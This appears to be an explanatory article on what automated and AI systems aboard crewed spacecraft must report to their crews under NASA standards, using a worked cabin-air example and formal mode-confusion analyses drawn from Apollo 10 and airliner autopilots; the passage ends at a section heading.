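# What an AI system in a spacecraft must tell its crew, and why strict communication requirements are hard to write

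## Crewed spacecraft, onboard automation and written requirements

A crewed spacecraft is run by the crew on board and a much larger team of flight controllers on Earth. Automated systems do part of the work of both groups. They keep the cabin air breathable, check equipment for faults, and can start an escape during launch before anyone has had time to react. The crew and controllers need to know what these systems are doing and what has gone wrong. Before a spacecraft is built, space agencies therefore write down what each system must tell the crew, in binding sentences called requirements. For American missions, the main collection of requirements is the second volume of NASA-STD-3001, a standard on human factors and living conditions in space, which NASA (2026) last revised in July.

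### Who supervises the spacecraft, and what distance changes

Ground controllers do most of the supervision. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides their work during a mission into four functions. Monitoring means using sensor data to determine the spacecraft's condition, with one controller tracking the power system and another the vehicle's orientation. Planning means deciding what the spacecraft and crew will do and when, usually days or weeks ahead. Execution means issuing commands and checking that each had the expected result. Fault management means noticing that something is wrong, tracing the cause and working out the consequences. Because ground controllers do so much of this work, crews can be small and vehicles fairly light and simple.

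The arrangement depends on nearly instant radio contact. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, controllers guided the crew through reconfiguring power and life support by hand. NASA's *HR-43*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, cites the case as one reason to let people outside a spacecraft monitor and control it. Apollo 13 was on its way to the Moon, and a signal between the Moon and Earth takes little more than a second each way. Mars is about 55 million to 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, and a crew with a question waits at least twice that long for an answer.

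Frank describes a test of how communication delay affects crews and flight controllers. In a mock-up of a deep-space habitat, the two teams worked through routine tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies with delays of a few seconds (the Moon), 50 seconds (a near-Earth asteroid) and 300 seconds (Mars). They tried each combination in two ways, once as the International Space Station operates today and once with planning and fault-management software, extra displays and a protocol for talking across the delay. Workload generally rose with the delay for both teams, and the added tools lowered it. Because the software, displays and protocol were tested together, the result does not show how much the software contributed. The longest delay tested, 300 seconds, is also near the short end of the range for Mars.

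A small crew cannot take over everything ground teams do now, so much of that work has to move into onboard software. The software must then provide the information that controllers now give the crew by radio.

Some of this independence is already mandatory. A separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023), requires any function whose loss would be catastrophic to be capable of autonomous operation. It defines "autonomous" as able to operate without any system on Earth, and "automated" as under automatic rather than human control. Under that definition of "autonomous", the rule would allow a design that relies on the astronauts, but *HR-39*, NASA's handbook page on the rule, adds that the vehicle must be able to put itself into a safe state even if the crew is absent or incapacitated.

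### Four things called AI

"AI" can refer to several kinds of onboard system. Automatic fault management compares sensor readings with those expected of healthy equipment, locates the failed part and may switch to a spare. A planner schedules activities within limits on power, time and crew. A decision aid diagnoses a problem, recommends an action or compares several, and leaves the choice to the operator. The operator is the person, on board or on the ground, who supervises or commands the system. A language-model assistant uses the technology behind chatbots to compose its answers, instead of choosing from messages engineers prepared in advance.

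These categories overlap. The same diagnostic software counts as fault management when it closes a valve and as part of a decision aid when it shows its finding to an astronaut. Someone writing requirements mainly needs to distinguish systems by who acts on the output and whether anyone could review the wording before flight.

Space station crews had used planning, fault management and decision aids by 2019. In one demonstration that Frank reports, astronauts managed a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops themselves, a job normally done by support teams on the ground. The software tracked 22 data items from the analyser, could detect 70 faults in it and drew up plans of up to six activities. Crews used the software 22 times over seven months, and crew and software together succeeded in 88 per cent of the analyser work, a figure that does not measure the software's performance separately.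 The laptops were non-critical equipment. In another demonstration, an astronaut used a single action to start a 59-command procedure that powered up an experiment rack, work that three flight controllers otherwise do.

Larger systems were further from operational use. A fault-management program for the Orion capsule covered about 3,500 ways equipment could fail, but its developers tested it on recorded and simulated data from an uncrewed flight. A management program for a whole habitat, which handled power and part of the life support and could respond to 159 faults, ran in a simulation with no crew aboard. Frank's account predates the current generation of language models.

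### How a requirement works

NASA-STD-3001 numbers each requirement and states it with the word "shall". Under requirement V2 6004, for example, the partial pressure of carbon dioxide in the cabin (the share of the total air pressure that the gas contributes) shall not exceed 3 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), averaged over one hour. A rationale below the requirement explains its purpose and the conditions for meeting it. Here, it discusses how much carbon dioxide the crew produces, how well the equipment removes it and whether ventilation prevents stagnant pockets. The "shall" sentence is binding, but the rationale is not. NASA-STD-8719.29 uses "should" for a recommendation, which designers are not required to follow, and "will" for an expected outcome.

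Before a requirement affects any hardware, the programme building that hardware, such as a lunar lander, agrees with NASA's technical authorities on which requirements apply. These authorities are officials for health, engineering and safety who work independently of the programme's management. The decision depends on factors such as destination, mission length and how long the crew would wait for medical care from Earth. The programme then tailors the requirements, which means adjusting them or seeking relief from them. NASA treats tailoring as a normal part of the process, but the programme must document each change and get formal approval from the health and medical authority. If a programme meets the intent of a requirement in another way, such as by following an equivalent industry standard, it doesn't need a waiver.

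The result is a set of programme requirements, which may repeat the agency's wording or replace it with something more detailed. These bind the company that builds the spacecraft only once they are in its contract. NASA states that the standard itself applies to contractors only through contract clauses, specifications or statements of work. Finally, the programme verifies by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test that the system meets each requirement. It needs an approved waiver for any requirement the system does not meet.

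The 3 mmHg limit on carbon dioxide is for normal operation. NASA left the limits for abnormal conditions out of the standard because they depend on the length of exposure, the work expected of the crew and access to medical care. Each programme therefore has to supply the limit that matters most after a carbon dioxide removal unit breaks down.

### Human rating

NASA-STD-8719.29, the standard that distinguishes "automated" from "autonomous", sets the technical conditions for human rating, NASA's process for deciding whether a space system is safe enough to carry people. The process ends with a certificate from the agency's Administrator, which the programme must hold before the first crewed flight. Many of the conditions are broad. One requires the space system to detect and announce faults that affect critical systems or crew health, without specifying how quickly or in what form. Those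 details have to come from elsewhere, and NASA lists both volumes of NASA-STD-3001 among the documents that the human-rating standard incorporates. If the two standards conflict, the human-rating standard takes precedence.

In an overview of how the two standards fit together, NASA divides the requirements of NASA-STD-3001 into those needed for human rating and those that mainly improve performance. Section 10.6, on automated and robotic systems, contains fourteen requirements, ten of which are in the first group. The other four include a requirement to notify the operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode (a setting that determines how a system responds to events and commands). That classification is open to question, because the rule explicitly concerns safety-critical operations. All four are still agency requirements, and a programme needs approval to drop any of them.

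### Human authority and the short-fuse exception

Section 10.6 is based on the principle that the human operator has ultimate authority over automation, which NASA explains as the power, in almost all cases, to override a system or shut it down. Two of the requirements make this principle binding. Automated systems must let the operator override them and shut them down safely, and must let the operator take control safely if they fail. The reporting requirements support this authority, because an operator who cannot tell what a system is doing has little basis for overriding it.

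The exception is that the section's requirements do not apply "when time to effect is too short to allow successful human ...". Time to effect is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. Launch is the clearest case. If a rocket is about to fail catastrophically, the human-rating standard requires the spacecraft to start the abort automatically, because waiting for a person could kill the crew. The crew and the ground must also be able to start an abort themselves.

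The exception is too loose. It does not specify how many seconds or minutes a person needs to respond, so somebody must decide this for each fault. It also covers all fourteen requirements, including those on information. Read literally, it would excuse a system from reporting an action because nobody could have prevented it. The reason for the exception does not justify this, since a crew that had no time to stop an automatic shutdown still has to deal with the result and needs to know about it. The exception appears in the section's introduction rather than as a numbered requirement with a "shall", so a programme has both room and reason to write a tighter one.

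NASA's human-rating standard requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation whenever switching to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophe. This test depends on the danger of the handover, while the test in section 10.6 depends on the time available, so the two can give different results. For example, a slow fault in a system too delicate to run by hand leaves the crew enough time to take over, but the handover would be too dangerous.

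### An example: the cabin-air manager

An invented example illustrates these rules. Four astronauts are travelling to Mars in a cabin of 100 cubic metres. In each compartment, an automated cabin-air manager measures total pressure, temperature, humidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide, the quantities NASA requires a spacecraft to display to the crew in real time. It measures carbon dioxide every five seconds, the rate NASA gives as an example for tracking trends in cabin gases.

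In automatic mode, the manager may change fan speeds, adjust the cycle of the carbon dioxide removal unit and switch to a smaller spare unit. If a step would disrupt the crew's work, the manager may only recommend it. Such steps include postponing exercise, because exercise raises carbon dioxide output, and turning off experiments to free power. In advisory mode, the manager may only recommend actions. In manual mode, the crew run the equipment directly. The crew can change the mode or shut the manager down at any time. Their authority to do so comes from the general override rule, because NASA's specific rule on crew control of the cabin atmosphere covers pressure, humidity, temperature, ventilation and oxygen, but not carbon dioxide.

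Each astronaut breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so if the removal unit stopped working completely, the partial pressure in this cabin would rise by about 0.7 mmHg an hour. From a steady 2 mmHg, the reading would pass 3 mmHg after nearly an hour and a half. The requirement limits the one-hour average, which lags behind a steady rise by half an hour and would pass 3 mmHg after almost two hours. If the unit lost only half its capacity, the crew would have at least twice as long.

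Two hours is enough time for a person to act, so the exception for short time to effect does not apply to the manager here. When Mars is at its farthest, a question to Earth and its answer take 44 minutes, so two hours allows only two exchanges. The true time to effect depends on abnormal limits that the programme has not yet set, and 3 mmHg is not the point at which harm begins.

Other parts can fail too. A fan may stop and let carbon dioxide collect around someone asleep while the average for the compartment looks normal. A sensor may stick at 2 mmHg while carbon dioxide rises, so the manager detects no problem to report and every display is wrong. The manager's own software may misdiagnose the fault and switch to a defective spare.

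The people who must be told about a fault need the information for different reasons. An astronaut in the affected compartment may have to leave it, and a colleague elsewhere in the vehicle may have to start the repair. When the air goes outside safe limits, NASA requires the alert to reach the crew both on the spot and remotely. Mission control needs the data to help with the diagnosis, but the data may be 22 minutes old when it arrives, and by then the manager may already have switched to the spare unit.

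## What an automated system must report about itself

When the cabin-air manager switches from a failing removal unit to the spare, the crew need to know which unit is running, how well it is working, whether the air will stay within limits and whether anyone has to act. NASA covers these facts in four requirements, V2 10161 to 10164. The requirements leave several terms undefined, so a programme that copies them into a contract must define those terms.

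V2 10161 contains most of these reporting requirements. It requires an automated system to give the operator its state, a projection of its future state, its health and its configuration. NASA says it wants operators to calibrate their trust, which means knowing when to rely on the system, when to watch it more closely and when not to use it at all.

### State, mode and configuration

A system's state is its current condition. NASA's examples include running, paused, stopped, faulted and overridden. Its mode determines what it will do next. Suppose a display shows that the carbon dioxide removal unit is running. If the unit failed while the manager was in automatic mode, the manager would switch to the spare. In advisory mode, carbon dioxide would rise until an astronaut acted. The display would show the same state before the failure in either mode, so the crew need to see the mode as well.

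V2 10161 does not clearly require the system to display its current mode. The word "mode" appears only in the item on projecting the future state, and a contractor could read that item as requiring the expected mode and not the current one. V2 10162 requires notice of mode changes, but a notice does not help an astronaut who was asleep when it appeared. NASA plainly wants the current mode on display, but it recommends a conspicuous indication of the mode only in the non-binding rationale to V2 10162. The aim is to prevent mode confusion, in which people act wrongly because they are mistaken about which mode the system is in. A programme can fix this omission by adding one sentence that requires the display to show the current mode at all times.

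Configuration means the values a system works from, including its input parameters and the conditions under which it starts or ends a task. One such value for the manager is the carbon dioxide level at which it switches to the spare unit. NASA requires that operators be able to change these values within safe limits. An astronaut might raise the switching level from 2.5 to 4 mmHg for a test and forget to restore it. The manager would then let carbon dioxide rise above 3 mmHg even though it was in automatic mode with sound equipment and accurate readings, and the crew could find the cause only by checking the configuration.

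A report of state can also be wrong in a way that NASA's list does not address. Neerincx's *Situated Cognitive Engineering for Crew Support in Space* recommends feedback on both the interface and the physical process it controls. If an astronaut orders the spare unit to start, the screen may confirm the order even though a jammed valve keeps air from reaching the unit. NASA requires a prompt, positive indication that a crew command has registered (V2 10022), but the click of a switch can satisfy that requirement. The manager should measure the airflow through the spare before reporting that it is running.

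### Health and forecasts

NASA lists "system health" without examples and counts "faulted" as a state, so health and state overlap. A useful distinction is that state is what the equipment is doing and health is how much it can still do. A carbon dioxide removal unit that has lost half its capacity is still running. The crew breathe out less carbon dioxide while they sleep, so the cabin reading may rise only slowly, and the loss becomes obvious when they start to exercise. With a report on the unit's health, they would know hours earlier.

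Sensors can usually measure state directly, but software often has to infer health. Neerincx describes SCOPE, a program that helps astronauts run and repair laboratory equipment in orbit. When sensor data isn't enough to identify a fault, SCOPE asks the astronaut to take a measurement. It chooses each measurement by weighing the effort involved against how much the result would narrow the diagnosis. Once one or more explanations are probable enough, it displays them and may suggest repairs. The cabin-air manager could work the same way, for example by asking someone to hold a portable meter at a vent. Its health report might then have to name two possible faults, because choosing one too early could lead the crew to work on the wrong part.

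Elsewhere, NASA's standard is more specific about equipment that the crew can maintain and that is already performing badly. For this equipment, V2 9122 requires live diagnostic data, possible faults and their locations, normal readings at test points, and recommended corrections. These items would help define "health" for the removal unit, but the requirement applies only after performance has dropped, and the operator also needs the health report before then.

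A forecast, unlike a current reading, depends on assumptions. Suppose the removal unit has just failed and the reading is 2.6 mmHg. If the unit has stopped completely, the level will pass 3 mmHg in roughly 35 minutes. If it has lost half its capacity, the crew have 70 minutes or more. A manager that cannot yet distinguish between these faults should give both times. A single figure of 50 minutes would be wrong in either case, and if the unit has stopped, it would overstate the time left by about 15 minutes.

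NASA mentions uncertainty in V2 10161, but only in an example that compares a vehicle's battery power with the distance it has to travel. A contractor could therefore argue that a forecast that states no uncertainty meets the requirement. The projection also covers the future of the automated system itself, including failures and losses of performance, so a forecast of cabin air alone would not meet the requirement. The manager should also report, for instance, that the spare unit can run for only six hours before it needs servicing.

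### Notice before and after a mode change

In the rationale to V2 10162, NASA asks designers to provide notice before a mode change in safety-critical operations and again when it happens. Suppose the crew have repaired a fan in advisory mode and the manager will return to automatic mode at 14:00. A warning at 13:50 lets an astronaut whose hand is still in the fan housing stop the change. A second notice at 14:00 confirms that the change took place. Without it, if the change failed, the crew would believe that the manager was handling the air when it was still waiting for their decisions.

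The system can report some changes only after they happen, such as when the manager's main computer fails without any sign of trouble and a simple backup controller takes over, leaving the crew to set fan speeds by hand. An astronaut who changes the mode needs no warning, although colleagues in other compartments may. The system can give advance notice of changes that it schedules or can forecast, such as a switch that will occur when carbon dioxide reaches a set level.

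The binding sentence does not specify when the notice must come, so a message after the event would always satisfy it. That vagueness makes the requirement harder for engineers to express in logic. NASA also leaves it to analysis to decide when a system must raise an alert for taking control from a person or moving to a higher level of automation. For the cabin-air manager, a programme could require ten minutes' warning of every scheduled change and a notice within a few seconds of any change, scheduled or not.

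### Responsibility and the record

V2 10164 requires automated systems to indicate whether the system or a human operator is responsible for performing a particular operation at a specific time. The system can have this responsibility while the crew keeps authority. In automatic mode, the manager is responsible for setting the fan speed, but the astronauts can override it at any moment. If the manager recommends postponing exercise, the crew is responsible for the decision, and nothing happens until they make it.

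NASA reports that operators who delayed an action have caused close calls in spaceflight, though it gives no details. Such a delay could happen if starting the spare unit required someone to open a valve by hand. The display could accurately read "paused" while the manager waited for the valve to open and the astronauts waited for the manager. A message that the manager is waiting for the crew to open the valve would end the deadlock. With four people aboard, even that may not be enough, since each could assume that another has gone to do it. V2 10164 distinguishes between human and machine but does not require the system to name the person.

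V2 10163 also requires automated systems to record operational and performance data and make them available to both the crew and the ground. A removal unit that loses one per cent of its capacity each day will look normal in any single reading, so the decline will show only in the record. The record also helps an astronaut who slept through a mode change to reconstruct it, and lets controllers on Earth study a fault without asking the crew to describe it. NASA sets no sampling rate or storage period. A manager that kept only hourly averages could arguably comply, although those averages would not show that it had switched between the two units six times in an hour.

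### Why silence is ambiguous

All of these reports depend on the information on the screen being current. Suppose an astronaut sees 2 mmHg and no warning on the display, and goes to bed. The air may be fine, but the display could look the same if a sensor cable had broken and the last good value was still on the screen, if the manager's software had crashed, or if the sensor was stuck and sending the same wrong value every five seconds.

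V2 10020 deals with part of this problem by requiring a visual indication when a data parameter is "stale, missing, unavailable, or unknown". If a cable broke, the number would change colour or carry a symbol, and the astronaut would know not to rely on it. A crash is harder to detect because software that has stopped cannot mark its own data as stale. The display has to do that independently, by counting the seconds since the last update.

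The requirement doesn't catch the stuck sensor, because its readings are still recent. To detect the problem, the manager has to compare those readings with other sensors' or with how a crew normally changes the air. Carbon dioxide levels vary as people sleep, eat and exercise, so a reading that stays constant all day suggests a fault. This is a sensor health problem, which falls under V2 10161.

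NASA does not define how old a value must be before it is stale. For carbon dioxide in this cabin, a limit of one minute would be reasonable. By then the manager would have missed twelve readings, and the level could have risen by only about 0.01 mmHg, even with the removal unit stopped. An hour would be too long. Cabin pressure after a large leak would need a much shorter limit. NASA also lets designers use one symbol for all four conditions. This keeps the display simple, but the crew can't tell from the symbol whether the last value is a minute old or the sensor never worked. Showing the time of the last measurement would solve this. It would also help mission control, which receives the data late.

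NASA requires the vehicle to alert the crew when the fire protection system fails (V2 9061). Without that alert, a silent smoke detector could mean either that there is no fire or that the detector is broken. A general duty to "provide" health information is weaker, because a manager could meet it by putting the information on a page that nobody opens.

### Lists reached by other routes

Like NASA, Tokadlı and Dorneich tried to work out what a crew needs to hear from automation. Their *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming requirements* (2023) covers two future jobs, flying an airliner with one pilot and running a spacecraft too far from Earth for live help. They studied documents and interviewed four airline pilots and two former astronauts, then mapped how crews make decisions today and how those decisions would have to change. They had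 built the spacecraft case in *Development of Design Requirements for a Cognitive Assistant in Space Missions* (2017) by looking for the points where decision-making would break down once mission control could no longer answer in time.

Tokadlı and Dorneich's work produced 33 requirements for an airliner and 22 for a spacecraft. They tested prototypes with 20 pilots and with 44 people in a simulated Mars station, reviewed 12 recent papers, and combined the results into 36 common requirements. They call these a starting point that still needs validation in realistic missions.

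The European Space Agency funded a separate project, the Mission Execution Crew Assistant (MECA), to design software that would help astronauts on Mars diagnose problems and plan their response. *The Mission Execution Crew Assistant* (Neerincx, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2008) draws its requirements from past missions, research on people working under pressure, and technology forecasts. It ties each requirement to a use case, a step-by-step account of how people and software would handle a situation. Eight agency experts reviewed the requirements, and later reviews and tests changed 38 and added 25, bringing the total to 167.

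One of the 167 requirements is impossible to test. It requires MECA to improve the crew's ability to perceive the condition of equipment and crew, in whatever detail is needed to guarantee their safety and the success of the mission. Neerincx and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are still abstract and expect them to become more precise later in development.

| Information | NASA | Tokadlı and Dorneich | Neerincx and colleagues |
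|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the equipment | Required | Required, on request | Required |
| Who performs which task | Required | Required, in checklists and procedures | Part of the collaboration function |
| Forecast of future condition | Required | No separate requirement | Prediction is a core function |
| Condition of the crew | Not in section 10.6 | Required | Required |

The three groups used different methods but agreed on equipment and tasks, which is fairly strong evidence that both belong on any such list. Neither Tokadlı and Dorneich's 36 requirements nor MECA's core functions include anything like NASA's rule on stale data. Perhaps this is because both projects were designing a capable partner, while a rule on missing data comes from thinking about broken instruments. The research lists also include the condition of the crew. NASA's section 10.6 covers only what the machine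 reports about itself, so it does not require the machine to notice that an astronaut has stopped responding.

MECA's main scenario also shows why a system should report how uncertain its forecasts are. An astronaut's spacesuit heater fails on the surface of Mars, and MECA predicts hypothermia and arranges a rescue. The astronaut then faints earlier than predicted, which the designers noted would reduce trust in the system. Four engineers who walked through the scenario suggested that MECA attach a confidence level to its advice.

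The evidence from tests is modest. Eleven people acted out the MECA scenario in a virtual environment while an experimenter performed most of the software's functions behind the scenes. Six found the support sufficient, and most of the others wanted a single overview page. Submarine operators then reviewed it favourably, but no astronauts took part. *Improving crew support methods in human-machine teams for long-durations missions* describes a later trial in which two groups of three used MECA for half an hour every other week during MARS-500, a 520-day simulation of a flight to Mars. These sessions consisted of training and games, so they tested prolonged use more than the reporting of faults. ESA's *Simulated Mars rover failure puts astronaut ePartners to test* describes a more relevant trial, in which a real robotic vehicle had a wheel failure during a simulated drive on Mars.

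All three lists leave open where the information should appear, which Tokadlı and Dorneich's Mars station experiment helps to answer. Some participants received an assistant's reports in one place, as text and sound. Others received the same information with graphics across the interface that showed what the assistant was doing. Under a light workload, participants resolved problems faster when the reports were in one place. Under a heavy workload, they were faster with the graphics, because they spent less time working out what the assistant was doing. A cabin-air manager that reports in only one place could therefore comply with V2 10161 and still slow the crew down in an emergency.

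Interviews alone produce a different sort of list. For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (2025), Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson asked three astronauts and twelve other specialists what a voice assistant for space would need. They mostly named qualities, such as flexibility, reliability and the ability to work without a link to Earth. One engineer wanted it to work "ten times out of ten". People who picture a good assistant seem to describe one that works, and the only way to find out what it must report when it fails is to go through failures step by step.

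### When nobody takes over

Handover is a hard test for the list because the system gives up control when its own information may be least reliable. Suppose the crew is asleep, the main removal unit has failed, the spare is performing poorly, and carbon dioxide has reached 3 mmHg. The manager cannot find the cause. V2 10172 requires a system that exceeds its operational safety threshold to take protective action or ask the operator to take control safely. The manager asks the sleeping crew to take control.

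V2 10173 requires the system to "maintain safe operations" if the operator does not take control when requested. For a rover, this may mean stopping. For the cabin-air manager, stopping would be the worst choice, because carbon dioxide would collect around the sleepers. It should keep the fans running and use whichever unit removes the most carbon dioxide. If both units are broken, no software can keep the air safe, so the requirement cannot be met. A programme has to define a fallback that the equipment can achieve and decide how long the crew can rely on it.

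It also has to define when a request has gone unanswered, because NASA sets no time limit. If no carbon dioxide is being removed, its level rises by about 0.1 mmHg in ten minutes and by 5.6 mmHg over eight hours of sleep. The manager can therefore wait a few minutes for a reply, but it must not wait until morning.

During the wait, a display designed to meet V2 10164 could mislead the crew about who is in control. If it switches to "crew in control" as soon as the manager makes its request, the job passes to people who do not know they have it. The manager should remain responsible until a particular astronaut accepts, and the display should show that the transfer is pending. If nobody accepts, the request should go to someone else. Tokadlı and Dorneich include a requirement that NASA's list lacks, that the system step in for an incapacitated crew member and notify the rest of the team and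 the ground. High levels of carbon dioxide can cause drowsiness and confusion, so this fault could disable the person the manager is trying to wake.

Once an astronaut responds, V2 10168 requires the system to let that person take control safely. NASA explains in the rationale that the information should help the operator confirm or rule out possible causes. The astronaut needs the raw readings, a list of what the manager has already tried, and an estimate of the time left. A diagnosis alone would not be enough, since a wrong diagnosis may be the reason the manager handed over control.

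The rationale to NASA's V2 10173 mentions alerting the operator to the degraded state and the transfer of control, but the binding sentence does not. V2 10162 would make a notice mandatory if the handover counts as a mode change in a safety-critical operation, so a programme should define it as one. The programme should also state that the exception for short time to effect does not apply to V2 10173. Read literally, that exception removes the duty to stay safe without an operator in emergencies that leave an operator no time to respond.

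## Whether the crew can predict the system from what it shows

A display can contain every item NASA requires and still leave an astronaut unable to tell what a button will do. NASA's list includes kinds of information, such as state and health, but does not specify how finely a display must divide them. A single label for automatic operation may be enough, or the crew may need five labels for different automatic modes. The display can't show every internal value, because nobody could read them all in an emergency.

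In the early 2000s, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal test of whether operators can predict a system from its display, in their work with NASA. A display is adequate for a task if an operator who knows only what it shows can always tell which task-relevant condition the system is in and which one it will enter after any event. The operator must know what the system will do if a pump fails, but does not have to foresee when the pump will fail.

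### Running two models together

The test starts with a model of the machine as a finite list of states and rules that give the next state after each event, known as a state machine. Events include crew commands and things that happen without the crew, such as an equipment failure or an automatic change of fan speed. Designers then sort the states into the conditions that matter for the task.

The display groups the machine's states by giving each one a label. States with the same label look identical to the crew. The operator's model is a second, smaller state machine built on those labels. It contains what the crew have learned from training and manuals, such as the fact that pressing Override when the display reads AUTO leads to Manual.

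To compare the two models, a program starts them in matching states and gives both the same events, in every possible order. Each step pairs the state the machine is in with the state the operator believes it is in. If the two states belong to different conditions, the pair is an error state. The program lists every error state it can reach and the events that lead there. Degani and Heymann also look for commands the machine accepts but the operator's model omits, and for commands the model includes but the machine ignores.

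### The AUTO label and the Override button

A reduced version of the cabin-air manager, without advisory mode or repairs, has five states. In the two normal states, the main carbon dioxide removal unit is working, with the fans at low speed in one and high speed in the other. In the degraded state, the main unit has failed and the manager is running the spare. In Manual, the crew run the equipment. In Standby, the fans turn but nothing removes carbon dioxide, because the spare must be restarted by hand before it accepts commands from the crew.

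| State | Label | Crew press Override | Crew press Resume | Main unit fails | Manager changes fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, low fans | AUTO | Manual | – | Degraded | Normal, high fans |
| Normal, high fans | AUTO | Manual | – | Degraded | Normal, low fans |
| Degraded | AUTO | Standby | – | – | – |
| Manual | MANUAL | – | Normal, low fans | Standby | – |
| Standby | STANDBY | – | Degraded | – | – |

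A dash means the event cannot occur or has no effect. For this task, the crew need to distinguish three conditions: the manager is controlling the air, the crew are controlling it, or nothing is removing carbon dioxide.

Suppose the main unit fails overnight and the manager switches to the spare. The label still correctly reads AUTO. In the morning, an astronaut who wants to run the equipment by hand presses Override and expects Manual, as in training. The manager goes to Standby instead, and carbon dioxide starts to rise. The astronaut believes the manager is in Manual, and this mismatch is an error state.

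An attentive astronaut may notice the label change to STANDBY, but only after the button press, which is too late to inform the decision to press it. More training would not help. The crew could learn that Override leads to Manual or to Standby, but they could not tell from the AUTO label which to expect.

The fix is for the display to read AUTO when the main unit is running and AUTO–SPARE when the spare is. The operator's model then has one more label and a rule that Override switches the system from AUTO–SPARE to Standby. Running the two models again produces no error states.

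The health report NASA already requires can do the same job as AUTO–SPARE, but only if it appears next to the label and the crew know that a failed main unit changes what the button does.

A programme could make the test binding by requiring that no label cover two task-relevant conditions, and that each event lead from any given label to only one label. Engineers could verify this by analysis before building a display. The programme would first have to agree on the list of conditions and events, which is likely to cause most of the argument.

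### Computing the smallest adequate display

Degani and Heymann also developed an algorithm to compute the smallest display that passes. It finds states that the crew never need to tell apart and merges them under one label.

The five states above form ten pairs. The algorithm first marks the seven pairs whose states belong to different conditions, because those states need different labels. This leaves the three pairs among the automatic states, and for these the algorithm checks where each event leads. Override takes the normal states to Manual and the degraded state to Standby. Because the algorithm has already marked the pair Manual and Standby, it also marks the two pairs that combine a normal state with the degraded one.

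Only the pair of normal states remains unmarked. Override takes both to Manual, a failure of the main unit takes both to the degraded state, and a change of fan speed switches between them. No event ever leads them to states that need different labels, so they can share one. The smallest adequate display therefore has four labels: AUTO, AUTO–SPARE, MANUAL and STANDBY. In larger machines, where many events can occur only in some states, designers may have several displays of the same smallest size to choose from.

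The number of labels the display needs depends on the task and the machine. If someone is asleep where carbon dioxide collects at low fan speed, the crew need to know the fan speed, so the display needs a fifth label. If engineers redesign the spare so that the crew can run it directly, Override leads to Manual from every automatic state, Standby becomes unnecessary, and two labels are enough. The crew would still need the other information NASA requires, but they would have one fewer rule to remember.

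### A mode confusion near the Moon

A well-documented case comes from Apollo 10, the May 1969 rehearsal for the first Moon landing. Thomas Stafford and Eugene Cernan were about to drop the lower half of their lunar module. The module's backup guidance system had an attitude hold mode, which kept its orientation steady, and an automatic mode, which turned the module to point one axis at the command module, the mission's other spacecraft. The crew intended to separate in attitude hold and checked the switch about four minutes beforehand.

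NASA's *Final Flight Evaluation Report for the Apollo 10 Mission* reconstructs the events from transmitted data. Less than a minute before separation, the mode changed to automatic for three seconds and back to attitude hold. About 40 seconds later, it changed to automatic again. The two halves separated four seconds after that, and the module swung at 19 degrees a second in pitch and more than 25 in roll and yaw. About 24 seconds after separation, the mode returned to attitude hold. The crew had also been dealing with a gyroscope that gave a false reading, and NASA concluded that they had inadvertently moved the switch while doing so.

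The data record how the switch was set, but not what the crew believed. Obviousman (2009), a member of an internet forum for space collectors, believed that Cernan had already moved the switch to attitude hold and that Stafford, not knowing this, moved it back, thinking he was selecting attitude hold. A forum post is weak evidence, but this account roughly fits the recorded sequence. The controls were also new, because NASA had replaced the rotary mode switch used on Apollo 9 with two toggle switches to improve reliability.

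This control panel would probably have passed Degani and Heymann's test, since each switch position had its own label and led to one kind of behaviour. The information was available, but the crew had to look at the switch at the right moment.

### An autopilot that no pilot could predict

On one widely used airliner, the display lacked information that pilots needed. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, studied the airliner's autopilot using descriptions published by Degani and his colleagues. Pilots choose a rate of climb and set a target altitude on a dial. A climbing aircraft levels off at the target if the target is above it, but climbs without limit if the target is below it. Near the target, the autopilot automatically switches to Capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft.

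Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet and Capture mode begins at 25,000. At 26,000 feet, the pilot changes the target. If the new target is 26,500 feet, the aircraft climbs to that altitude and levels off. If it is 25,500, the aircraft descends to that altitude and levels off. If it is 24,500, the aircraft climbs without limit, although a pilot could reasonably conclude from the first two cases that in Capture mode it always goes to the selected altitude.

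This happens because the autopilot stores the altitude at which Capture mode began and compares the new target with that altitude. The display does not show the stored altitude, and pilots do not know it exists.

Rushby looked for such faults with Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a model checker, which is a program that explores every state a system can reach. He reduced altitude to eleven levels and had the imaginary pilot believe that Capture mode always goes to the selected altitude. Murφ then checked whether the pilot's expectation of levelling off always matched what the autopilot would do. It explored a few hundred states in a fraction of a second and printed a sequence of events that ended in the unlimited climb.

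A real crew experienced this fault in 1989. They were climbing through 26,500 feet towards 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the dial, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute and gave no altitude warning. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet.

Rushby also tested the behaviour implied by the training manual and found the opposite surprise, in which the aircraft levels off when the pilot expects it to keep going. No compromise between the two models can work, because the outcome depends on the altitude at which Capture mode began, which the pilots cannot see. A pilot could in theory write it down each time, but Rushby does not consider this realistic in flight.

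Rushby proposes two repairs that would allow a simple and accurate mental model. One is to add a light that shows whether the aircraft will level off, which works like splitting the AUTO label. The other is to change the autopilot so that turning the dial in Capture mode always sends the aircraft to the new altitude. The 1989 crew suggested a narrower fix that would stop the aircraft from climbing above its last assigned altitude. Rushby accepts that this would have prevented their incident but thinks the autopilot would still be hard to predict.

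A repair can also introduce a new fault. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, examined an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain climbing to 5,000 feet adjusted the rate of climb just after the autopilot had begun to level off. This cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft climbed to about 5,500 feet. The model checker Murφ found the fault in 0.24 seconds.

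Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had already found this mismatch by hand and suggested changes to the autopilot. When Rushby checked the changed design with Murφ, he found that pressing the altitude-hold button would now cancel the planned levelling off at the target altitude. Fixing that exposed another mismatch, and it took a further change before the search found no errors. A programme that changes a label or a mode should therefore repeat the whole check.

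### When people forget or simplify

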